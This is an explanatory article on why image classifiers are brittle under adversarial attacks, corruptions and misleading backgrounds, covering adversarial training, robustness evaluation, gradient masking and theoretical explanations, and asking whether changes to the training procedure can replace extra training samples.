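# Can changes to the optimisation replace data augmentation and robust training with extra samples?

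## What is brittleness, and what can training change to reduce it?

Many machine-learning models are brittle, meaning that they lose much of their accuracy, or of their good behaviour more generally, when inputs differ from the training examples in ways a person would ignore. To reduce brittleness, engineers can train on more inputs, such as noisy copies of the existing images, images that an attack has altered, or new photographs. They can also keep the same data and change how training uses them. The first approach takes more computation, and somebody has to decide beforehand which changes the extra inputs should cover, so it would be convenient if the second could replace it.

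*RobustBench*, a public ranking and library of image classifiers by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists an ordinary convolutional network with standard training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network's clean accuracy (its accuracy on unaltered test images) is 94.78%. Its accuracy falls to 0.00% under a strong attack that can shift each pixel value by up to 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. In heavy artificial fog, it classifies 74.4% of a thousand test images correctly.

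A third failure is that accuracy depends on the background, which is easier to show on larger photographs because the object can be cut out of the scene. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut objects out of pictures from ImageNet, a much bigger collection, and pasted them onto other backgrounds. ResNet-50, a widely used network, scored 82.3% when the new background came from a picture of the same class and 76.3% when it came from a random class. Both test sets were cut and pasted in the same way, so editing marks alone do not explain the six-point gap. Newer models have the same weakness. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 of them, including models that learn from images and text together. Accuracy was about 9 to 19 points lower on the most distantly related backgrounds than on the most closely related ones.

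In the first failure, someone chooses the perturbation to fool this particular model. Fog is one of the common corruptions, which are noise, blur, weather and compression effects that nobody chose to fool the model. The background is a misleading cue, a pattern that goes with the label in the training data but not everywhere the model is used. A remedy for one of these failures can make another worse. In the fog test above, three classifiers trained against attacks scored between 22.0% and 38.8%, far below the undefended one, although Croce and colleagues add that such training helps on average across all the corruption types.

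### Places to intervene in training

A network has adjustable numbers, its weights $w$. For an input $x$ with correct label $y$, a loss $L(w; x, y)$ measures how bad the network's output is. Training looks for weights with a low average loss over the $n$ samples,

$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(w; x_i, y_i),$$

and it does so in small steps. At each step the algorithm draws a batch of $B$ samples, computes the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the weights change), and moves the weights a little the other way:

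$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i \in \text{batch}} \nabla_w L(w; x_i, y_i).$$

In these two lines, we can change the samples $(x_i, y_i)$, $L$, the update rule, or how the run ends. We can change $L$, for instance, by adding a penalty on overconfident outputs. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) changes the update rule by computing each gradient at weights first moved in the direction that raises the loss. At the end of the run, we can stop early or average the weights from many steps.

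These interventions differ in whether training feeds the model any input that is not in the original set. Methods that do so use extra samples, whether those are flipped, fogged, attacked, generated or newly collected. All other methods are procedure changes. Label smoothing, which replaces a label of "certainly a cat" with "very probably a cat", is a procedure change because it alters the target but adds no image, and one can write it as a different loss on the same samples. Xiao and colleagues used extra samples when they trained a network on images of objects pasted onto random backgrounds. Its accuracy on such images was 17.3 points higher than that of a network with ordinary training, but it lost some accuracy on the original photographs.

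In practice, training recipes combine changes to the optimisation with extra samples. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used random crops and flips in their CIFAR-10 experiments, and these count as extra samples. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in the paper that introduced *RobustBench*, observe that the best entries combined training on attacked images with additional data, early stopping and weight averaging. So a claim that a change to the training procedure has replaced extra samples is incomplete without a list of the extra samples still used.

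### Adversarial training

The best-known defence against chosen perturbations is adversarial training. It replaces the loss on each sample with the worst loss that an attacker could cause nearby:

$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(w; x_i + \delta, y_i).$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the input and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is training.

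Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a network of useful size, so Mądry and colleagues approximate the solution with projected gradient descent (PGD).

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the input gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to the input, which shows how fast the loss rises when each pixel value changes.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss.
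4. Project back into the allowed region, so that a value which began at 100 under a budget of 8 stays between 92 and 108.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.

With step size $\alpha$ and projection $\Pi$, each round is $x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(w; x^t, y))\big)$. The method is called descent because it descends on the negative loss. The CIFAR-10 experiments used a budget of 8, with 7 steps of size 2 during training and 20 steps for the hardest test. The network scored 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under the 20-step attack. The same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training, so the protection lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 percentage points.

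The quality of the inner search matters a great deal. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes one large step instead of several small ones. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network on FGSM images with a large budget, it overfitted to that narrow set of images and showed no robustness against PGD. When they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around a given image, the final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that other gradient-based attacks will not do much better. This doesn't prove that PGD finds the worst case, since a rare, much worse perturbation could still exist.

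Adversarial training counts as training with extra samples under the test above, although its formula looks like a change to the optimisation. This is because, once the attack has found $\delta$, the weight update is the ordinary one with $x_i + \delta$ in place of $x_i$. Mądry and colleagues describe it as "normally training the network on the perturbed input", and they justify it with Danskin's theorem, under which the gradient at the worst perturbation is a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for their networks, but the loss fell steadily in their experiments. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) gives the same update, and Gupta and Passerone (2025), in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, describe adversarial training as a way of augmenting the training data.

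Other researchers separate optimisation from extra samples differently. Mądry and colleagues present all of adversarial training as robust optimisation. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) treats it as both a constrained learning problem and a game between attacker and defender. The ranking by Croce and colleagues has an "extra data" column that doesn't count attacked images, and one of the top three CIFAR-10 entries in their paper has no tick in that column even though it used additional synthetic images. None of these choices is wrong, but if adversarial training counts as optimisation, then the claim that optimisation can replace extra samples is true almost by definition, and the practical question of whether one can do without the additional inputs remains unanswered.

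### Measuring robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Computing it exactly is intractable in general, so researchers run an attack and measure the share of inputs that the classifier still labels correctly. Croce and colleagues stress that this share is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack may find a fooling perturbation that the first one missed.

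The budget is set in a norm, a way of measuring the size of a change. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget is $\varepsilon = 8/255$ on CIFAR-10, and a common one on ImageNet is 4/255. The $\ell_2$ norm is the straight-line distance between the original and changed images, and the usual CIFAR-10 budget is 0.5. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an attacker who spreads this $\ell_2$ budget evenly can move each value by only about 2 steps of 255, while one who concentrates it can move a single value across half its range. Robust accuracies under different norms or budgets are not comparable.

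Some researchers doubt that the standard setting represents real attacks well. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that perturbations of 8/255 are so strong that even simple detectors catch nearly all of them, and that results on small images do not carry over well to larger ones. This is a fair objection to treating the scores as a measure of security. It is a weaker objection to using them to compare two training methods under identical conditions, though a ranking on CIFAR-10 may not hold elsewhere.

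To make such comparisons reliable, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that need no tuning by the user. Two are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls, each with a different loss. The third searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and uses only the model's output scores, not its gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. Croce and Hein tested 49 published models with deterministic defences and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one, by more than 10 points for 13 of them. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues lost only 3 points, from 47.04% to 44.04%. AutoAttack remains in wide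 use; *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses it for its fixed settings and its diversity.

Robustness to common corruptions is measured differently, because no attacker is searching for the worst case. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet pictures with noise, blur, weather and digital distortions. On such images, *RobustBench* averages accuracy over corruption types and severities. The average can hide a bad result on one type, as the fog figures show.

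To test whether a model relies on misleading cues, researchers often report worst-group accuracy. They sort the test images into groups by label and cue, and report the accuracy in the group where the model does worst. Suppose 950 of 1,000 photographs show cows on grass or camels on sand, and the other 50 show cows on sand or camels on grass. A classifier that uses only the ground scores 95% overall but 0% in each of the last two groups.

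### Gradient masking

A gradient-based attack can fail either because no perturbation within the budget fools the model, or because many do but the gradients are no use for finding them. The second case is called gradient masking, and it makes a model look robust when it is not.

Masking needs no elaborate machinery. A classifier produces a raw score, or logit, for each class, and the highest score wins. Multiply all the logits by a thousand and every decision stays the same, but the probabilities computed from them move to almost exactly 1 and 0. With $z_i$ for the logits and $p_i$ for the probabilities, the input gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss is

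$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i .$$

When $p_y$ is close to 1 and the other probabilities are close to 0, every term in the gradient is nearly zero, and the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model with this problem. Its accuracy was 81.30% on clean images and 79.67% under their PGD variant on the cross-entropy loss, but only 40.22% under the full AutoAttack. Dividing the logits by a constant made ordinary PGD far more effective.

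This is a particular danger for procedure changes. A change to the loss can alter the size of the logits, and with it the gradients an attack relies on, without moving the boundary between one class and another. Training against a strong attack offers some protection here, because the model has to get right the very images that the attack finds. (Training against a weak attack does not, as the FGSM result shows.)

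For example, *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) proposed adding three logit penalties to the loss. Logit squeezing penalises large logits, and clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of two unaltered images. The paper reported that both were competitive defences with much less computation. The third penalty pairs each image with its attacked version, so it uses extra samples. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) also proposed label smoothing and logit squeezing as easy ways to imitate adversarial training. But *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) examined the three logit penalties and found that squeezing and clean pairing made the attacker's search harder without making the network more robust. It concluded that pairing with attacked images may give some robustness, though much less than originally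 claimed.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, had already found that seven of nine defences at one leading conference that year relied on unusable gradients. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other in part. Many of the seven transformed or randomised something at test time, so they do not count as procedure changes here. Still, the two defences that did not rely on unusable gradients were both forms of adversarial training.

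Athalye and colleagues also list warning signs of masking. Something is wrong if a one-step attack beats a many-step one, if an attack without access to the model's gradients beats one with access, or if random guessing finds fooling images where a gradient-based search finds none. Something is also wrong if a larger budget does not help the attacker, or if an unlimited budget does not bring accuracy to zero. The absence of these signs proves little. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, although it does not cover every form of masking.

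A weak attack can make even an undefended model look robust. Gupta and Passerone used two attacks with the same budget on a large modern network that had perfect accuracy on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Its accuracy was 89.4% under FGSM and 8.4% under PGD. AutoAttack is much more reliable, but it can also overestimate robustness. For one model with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, AutoAttack gave 18.50%, and Croce and colleagues then lowered the figure to 7.40% just by restarting Square Attack 30 times. They had noticed that Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, was doing much better than the gradient-based attacks. AutoAttack now raises a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below what the gradient-based attacks reach.

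## Where does brittleness come from?

Researchers disagree about why ordinary training produces brittle networks. They have blamed too few samples, fragile patterns in the data, the particular solution the optimiser finds among those that fit the data, and too few parameters. These explanations imply different remedies, so whether changes to the optimisation can replace extra samples depends partly on which is right. Most of the evidence concerns perturbations that an attacker chooses.

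### Too few samples

The argument that training sets are too small starts from a problem simple enough to solve exactly. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) considered two classes of points with $d$ coordinates. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the point is $x = y\theta + \text{noise}$, where $\theta$ is an unknown vector of length $\sqrt{d}$. The noise in each coordinate is Gaussian with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of order $d^{1/4}$. This is much larger than the signal, so any one coordinate predicts the label poorly, but all of them together predict it well.

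One labelled sample $(x, y)$ is enough for accuracy. With high probability, the classifier that sets $w = yx$ and labels each new point $x'$ by the sign of $w \cdot x'$ has an error of at most 1%.

Robustness takes more. Suppose an attacker may change every coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$, and let $w$ be the average of $y_i x_i$ over $n$ samples. For a new point, the score $y\,(w \cdot x)$ is about $d$ on average, and the attacker can lower it by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of $w$'s coordinates. Averaging leaves noise of about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ in each coordinate, so for small $n$ that sum is roughly $d\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. Leaving out constants, the classifier withstands the attack only if

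$$d > \varepsilon\,\frac{d\,\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad n > \varepsilon^2\sigma^2 \approx \varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}.$$

Schmidt and colleagues proved that about this many samples suffice, and that no learning algorithm can succeed with far fewer (the two bounds differ by a factor of $\log d$). With too few samples, the best estimate of the class centres has coordinates so small that the attacker can shift both classes onto the same spot. The robust error is then close to one half, no better than always giving the same answer.

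The bound also covers adversarial training, since it is a procedure applied to the same $n$ samples. In this model, only newly collected samples help. A generator trained on the $n$ samples adds no information, so if generated images improve robustness in practice, earlier training had not used all the information in the original data. Augmenting real photographs is a little different because it adds the engineer's knowledge of which changes preserve the label.

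On CIFAR-10, Schmidt and colleagues trained a network that fitted the whole training set even under attack. Its robustness did not generalise well to new images: it classified only 47% of test images correctly under attack, against about 87% of clean ones. On over 600,000 photographs of house numbers, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer samples than robust accuracy.

The size of the gap depends on the distribution, though. If every coordinate is exactly $+1$ or $-1$ before the attack, rounding each one to the nearer value undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, and one sample is again enough. Images of handwritten digits are nearly black and white, and adding a rounding layer greatly reduced the number of samples needed there, but it made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that in the worst case over all distributions,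 robust learning needs no more samples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. This is consistent with the result of Schmidt and colleagues, who chose a distribution on which ordinary learning needs unusually few samples. The same $\sqrt{d}$ gap also appears when a trained model learns a task from examples in its input. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that one example then suffices for ordinary prediction and about $\sqrt{d}$ for robust prediction.

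### Predictive but fragile patterns

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that networks are brittle because they have learnt real patterns in the data. They define a feature as any function $f$ of the input. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label on average, meaning that $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$ is clearly positive. It is robust if this expectation stays clearly positive after an attacker applies the worst allowed perturbation to each input. A non-robust feature is useful but fails under attack. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it does not favour an animal's ears over a faint texture that predicts the class equally well.

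To test the idea, they built a training set that looks mislabelled. For example, they might take a picture of a dog, choose "cat" as the target, perturb the picture slightly until an ordinary classifier classified it as a cat, and label it "cat". A person still sees a dog. They then trained a new classifier only on such pictures and tested it on unaltered CIFAR-10 images with their correct labels. When they chose the targets at random, its accuracy was 63.3%, compared with 95.3% for a classifier trained on the original data and 10% for random guessing.

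Visible features may have helped the classifier in that version. In a stricter version, every picture of a given class received the same wrong label, so a classifier that relied on visible features would give wrong answers. Accuracy was still 43.7%. The classifier can only have achieved this by learning from the perturbations, so they must contain patterns that predict the true class.

In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the fragile patterns. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and altered it until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded to it as it did to the original. Ordinary training on the altered images produced a classifier with good clean accuracy and substantial robustness. When they used an ordinary network to build the images, the resulting classifier had almost no robustness. So changing the data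 can be enough to produce robustness without changing the optimiser. But the method still needs adversarial training, because the altered images pass on what the adversarially trained network learnt.

On this account, collecting more ordinary photographs should not help much, because they contain the same patterns. Training has to discourage the model from using those patterns. Adding attacked samples does this, and a loss that penalises sensitivity to tiny changes might too. Either method should reduce clean accuracy somewhat, because the model gives up useful information. Ilyas and colleagues add that fragile patterns may not be the only cause of brittleness.

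### The optimiser's choice among solutions

A large network can fit its training data in many ways, and the data may not determine which one training returns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. In their simplest example, early case counts in an epidemic grow at a rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is how long a person stays infectious. Many pairs of $\beta$ and $D$ give the same growth rate, so they fit the early counts equally well, but they predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude. The forecast depends on the starting value of $D$ in the fitting procedure.

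D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with structural failure, where using a misleading cue improves accuracy on the training distribution. One skin-cancer classifier, for example, relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Every model with the best possible fit would use such marks, so choosing among those models cannot remove the fault. Identically trained models should share the same defects if the failure is structural, but should differ if the cause is underspecification.

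They therefore trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. Clean accuracy was 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated images the mean was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points, and clean accuracy did not predict which copies did better. So the random seed did affect robustness. But accuracy fell by 56 points on average and differed by only a few points between seeds, so most of the drop was common to every run. That shared drop could be structural or come from a preference that every run of the same optimiser shares.

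Such a preference is called implicit bias, the tendency of an optimiser to reach some solutions that fit the data rather than others. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that implicit bias alone can produce brittleness. They studied networks with one hidden layer, trained by gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The $n$ training points lie on a sphere of radius $\sqrt{d}$, nearly at right angles to one another. A robust network for these points is easy to construct by giving each point its own hidden unit, active on that point and inactive on the others. An attacker must then move a point by a distance of order $\sqrt{d}$ to change its predicted label.

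Gradient flow ends up elsewhere. Under the usual classification losses, once it fits the data its weights converge in direction to a stationary point of

$$\min_w \tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i f(w; x_i) \ge 1 \;\text{ for all } i,$$

which asks for the smallest weights that classify every sample with a fixed margin. Vardi and colleagues showed that at every such point, one perturbation proportional to $\sum_i y_i x_i$ changes the label of all the training examples (added for one class and subtracted for the other). If both classes are well represented, its length is at most of order $\sqrt{d/n}$. With about $d$ almost orthogonal points, the attacker needs only a perturbation of constant length, however large $d$ is. A wider network makes no difference.

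Their theorem applies only to the training points, and it requires a training set no larger than roughly the input dimension $d$. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi et al., 2023) removes both restrictions for data in $k$ well-separated clusters. Gradient flow reaches a network that classifies new points accurately, yet a perturbation of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ changes its predictions. A network with one unit per cluster would withstand perturbations of up to $\sqrt{d}/8$, because its output near a given point depends only on the direction of that point's cluster. The trained network's output depends on the directions of all $k$ clusters, so small steps along each of them add up.

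These theorems concern shallow networks and neatly clustered data, and the bias can also favour robustness. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) analyses a setting in which gradient flow converges towards a robust network. Evidence from real images is less direct. Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023) argue in *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods* that training leaves a network's use of irrelevant image frequencies under-constrained. If this diagnosis is right, a different loss or optimiser could make a network more robust with the same samples and little loss of clean accuracy. However, a proof that a better solution exists does not provide a method for finding it.

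### Too few parameters

A model might also be too small to fit its data smoothly. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that causes it. They consider $n$ samples with $d$ coordinates and noisy labels, and a model with $p$ parameters that fits the training data more closely than the noise should allow. With high probability, and up to logarithmic factors, every such model has

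$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

About $n$ parameters are enough to fit the data, but fitting them smoothly takes about $nd$.

The proof starts with a single function chosen before anyone sees the data. In high dimensions, a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ takes nearly the same value almost everywhere, so the chance that it fits $n$ random labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^{p}$ distinguishable functions. For one of them to fit, $p$ must be at least about $nd/L^2$, and rearranging gives the bound. The functions are nearly constant only if the inputs satisfy an assumption called isoperimetry, which holds for Gaussian data and for points spread evenly over a sphere. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extended the result to inputs that don't satisfy it.

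More samples make this problem worse, because the bound grows with $\sqrt{n}$. A better optimiser cannot help either, because the bound holds for every function in the class that fits the data this closely, however training found it. But Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training once the error reaches the noise level avoids the bound, since the theorem's condition is then never met, so a change to the training procedure may still help.

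It is unclear how far the theorem applies to real networks. Bubeck and Sellke estimate that a robust ImageNet model would need $10^{10}$ to $10^{11}$ parameters, when robustly trained networks of the time had $10^8$ to $10^9$, but they call this reasoning highly speculative. It depends on a guess at the effective dimension of photographs, and it ignores constants. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) gives a version with explicit constants, including a factor of 1/512 in the bound. For standard input distributions, it rules out a Lipschitz constant of 1 only for models with fewer than about $nd/260{,}000$ parameters. Such constants are usually loose, so the true threshold may be much higher, but the theorem does not establish the ImageNet figure.

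There is also evidence that size is not what limits networks on small images. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that networks can fit attacked training images even when the labels are completely random. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Li and Li, 2023) explains how a network can do this and remain brittle. It can classify most inputs in the ordinary way and memorise a small ball around each training point, which takes only about $nd$ extra parameters for $n$ training points in $d$ dimensions. Robustness on new points can, in the worst case, require a number of parameters exponential in $d$. A network may therefore be large enough to fit attacked training images but too small to be robust on new ones.

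### How the explanations fit together

Several of these results describe different conditions, so they can all be true. Schmidt and colleagues and Frei and colleagues both study Gaussian clusters whose centres lie at distance $\sqrt{d}$ from the origin, but the noise per coordinate, $\sigma$, is of order $d^{1/4}$ for Schmidt and colleagues and at most 1 for Frei and colleagues. By the calculation for two classes above, one sample is enough for robustness when $\sigma \le 1$, so the brittleness in the setting of Frei and colleagues comes from the solution the optimiser reaches rather than from a shortage of samples. When the clusters are tight, copying the label of the nearest training point would be far more robust than the network trained on the same data.

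Extra samples can still correct that choice. Suppose we add to the training set a copy of each point, moved by the perturbation that fools the network, and keep the original label. The network misclassifies these copies, so it no longer fits the data, and the optimiser has to find another solution. That solution may have its own weakness, which is a reason for adversarial training to compute new perturbations at every step. More samples from the same clusters would not have this effect, since the theorem holds even when the training set is much larger than $d$. In the epidemic example, too, one can determine the forecast by collecting data on how long patients stay infectious or by constraining $D$ in the fitting procedure.

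The explanations based on fragile patterns and on the optimiser's choice also overlap. Ilyas and colleagues describe a distribution on which some classifiers are perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but training with a standard loss produces one that is accurate and fragile. *Feature Averaging* (2024) argues that gradient descent tends to average features it should keep separate, and links this averaging to both non-robust features and the number of parameters.

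Recent, more direct tests suggest that fragile patterns are only part of the cause of brittleness. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses an ensemble of models to distinguish attacks that manipulate non-robust features from those that do not. It finds that supposedly robust datasets still contain non-robust features, which weakens the claim that the companion experiment by Ilyas and colleagues removed them cleanly. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) argues that robust models do more than ignore particular features, because the whole set of inputs that they treat as examples of a class has fewer dimensions. Neither result invalidates the experiment with mislabelled images.

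Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, found that overlap between concepts may also contribute to brittleness. When a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, their representations must overlap, so a change aimed at one concept disturbs others. In small synthetic networks, this overlap was enough to create vulnerability, and the attacks PGD found matched the directions predicted from it. It is still unclear whether overlap matters as much in large image classifiers.

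Varying the input dimension is of limited help in separating the explanations. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) compared networks trained on the same kinds of images at different resolutions. On one dataset, the average squared change per pixel needed to fool a network was about 15 times smaller at resolution 400 than at resolution 64. But a shortage of samples, the optimiser's bias and a shortage of parameters all become more serious as $d$ grows, at least in the theorems above, so any of them could contribute to this effect, and the paper does not settle what causes it.

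### Predictions

Changing either the data or the procedure while holding the other fixed is more informative. For each possible cause of brittleness, the table gives the result to expect if it were the main one.

| Main cause | Only the data change | Only the procedure changes |
|---|---|---|
| Too few samples | New samples raise robust accuracy; altered copies of old ones help less | Little gain once training uses all the information in the samples |
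| Fragile patterns | Attacked samples help; more ordinary samples do not | A loss that penalises sensitivity helps, probably at some cost in clean accuracy; other changes do little |
| Optimiser's choice | Samples that expose the bad solutions help; more of the same kind do not | Large gains are possible at little cost in clean accuracy |
| Too few parameters | No lasting gain at a fixed model size; more samples increase the size needed | No gain, except from stopping before the model fits the noise |

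## When do extra samples and a changed loss amount to the same thing?

Changing the data and changing the procedure, which are listed as separate experiments in that table, are sometimes equivalent. Training on altered inputs can minimise the same function as training on the original inputs with an extra term in the loss, and then the extra term can fully replace the extra samples. This equivalence can be exact for linear models, but for networks it is an approximation that gets worse as the changes to the input get larger.

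### Random noise on the inputs

Suppose a linear model predicts $y$ with $w \cdot x$, and training minimises the squared error. Now replace each input $x$ with $x + \xi$, where $\xi$ is fresh random noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ in every coordinate, uncorrelated between coordinates. Averaged over the noise, the loss on one sample is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big(y - w\cdot(x+\xi)\big)^2 = (y - w\cdot x)^2 - 2\,(y - w\cdot x)\,\mathbb{E}[w\cdot\xi] + \mathbb{E}\big[(w\cdot\xi)^2\big] = (y - w\cdot x)^2 + \sigma^2\|w\|^2 .$$

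The cross term is zero because the noise has mean zero. So training on infinitely many noisy copies is the same as training on the original samples with a penalty on the squared length of $w$, which is ridge regression. The noise doesn't have to be small or Gaussian.

Take two points, $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$, and fit a line through the origin with slope $w$. Ordinary least squares gives $w = 1$. With $\sigma^2 = 0.5$, the average loss is

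$$\tfrac12\big[(1-w)^2 + (2-2w)^2\big] + \tfrac12 w^2 = \tfrac52(1-w)^2 + \tfrac12 w^2,$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives $w = 5/6 \approx 0.83$. Actual extra samples lead to the same place. Replace each point with two copies, one moved left and one moved right by $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$, and keep the labels. The least-squares slope is $\sum xy / \sum x^2 = 10/12$, which is again $5/6$. (Copies with randomly drawn noise would match this only on average.)

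The flatter line has a mean squared error of 0.07 on the original points, compared with 0 for the steeper line. On noisy inputs, its error is 0.42, compared with 0.50 for the steeper line. This is a small example of the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, which is the same whether it comes from copies or a penalty.

### A worst-case attacker

An attacker who picks the worst change, instead of a random one, also has a simple effect on a linear model. Let the classifier output the sign of $w\cdot x + b$. Its margin on a sample is $y\,(w\cdot x + b)$, which is positive when the answer is right. If the attacker can add any $\delta$ with $\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$, the smallest margin is

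$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,\big(w\cdot(x+\delta)+b\big) = y\,(w\cdot x+b) - \varepsilon\,\|w\|_*, \qquad \|w\|_* = \max_{\|\delta\|\le 1} w\cdot\delta .$$

Here $\|w\|_*$ is the dual norm of $w$, which is the sum of the absolute weights for an $\ell_\infty$ attacker, as in the two-class example of Schmidt and colleagues, and the ordinary length of $w$ for an $\ell_2$ attacker. With $w = (3, -4)$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the first attacker removes 0.7 from the margin and the second removes 0.5. Subtracting $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ from each margin gives the worst-case loss exactly, so adversarial training of a linear classifier doesn't require generating any attacks.

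This is still a little different from adding a penalty to the loss. Under the hinge loss, $\max(0,\, 1 - \text{margin})$, the attacked loss on a sample is

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 - y\,(w\cdot x+b) + \varepsilon\|w\|_*\big).$$

The extra term is inside the maximum, so it has no effect on a sample that is already far enough on the correct side of the decision boundary. A separate penalty on $\|w\|_*$ would keep shrinking the weights even when every sample met this condition.

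Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, identified an attacker for whom the separate penalty is exactly right. A support vector machine is a linear classifier trained with the hinge loss and a penalty on the size of $w$. Give the attacker a single budget $c$ to divide among all the training samples, and suppose that no linear classifier gets every sample right. The robust problem is then equivalent to

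$$\min_{w,b}\; c\,\|w\|_* + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(0,\,1 - y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\big).$$

The proof uses the fact that every $w$ misclassifies at least one sample. The hinge loss increases linearly there, so an attacker who uses the whole budget on that sample raises the total loss by $c\|w\|_*$. Splitting the budget can't raise it further, because each share raises the loss on its own sample by at most the share times $\|w\|_*$.

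Adversarial training assumes a stronger attacker, who has a full budget for every image. With $n$ samples and a budget of $c$ for each, the total disturbance can reach $nc$, and the matching penalty can be $n$ times as large. Xu and colleagues consider this too pessimistic when the disturbances are natural noise. But if a real attacker can alter every input, the larger budget is appropriate, and a standard support vector machine with a total budget of $c$ guards against much less.

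### Transformations that keep the label

Flips, crops and small rotations are the most common extra samples in image training. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, analyse the usual recipe, in which a program applies a random transformation $g$ to each sample before each weight update. They show that this is ordinary stochastic gradient descent on a different loss,

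$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}_g\, L(w;\, g x_i,\, y_i),$$

which averages the old loss over all the transformed versions of each sample. They call the set of those versions the sample's orbit. Data augmentation is thus always a changed loss in this sense. But computing the new loss still requires running the model on transformed inputs, so rewriting the formula does not remove the need for them.

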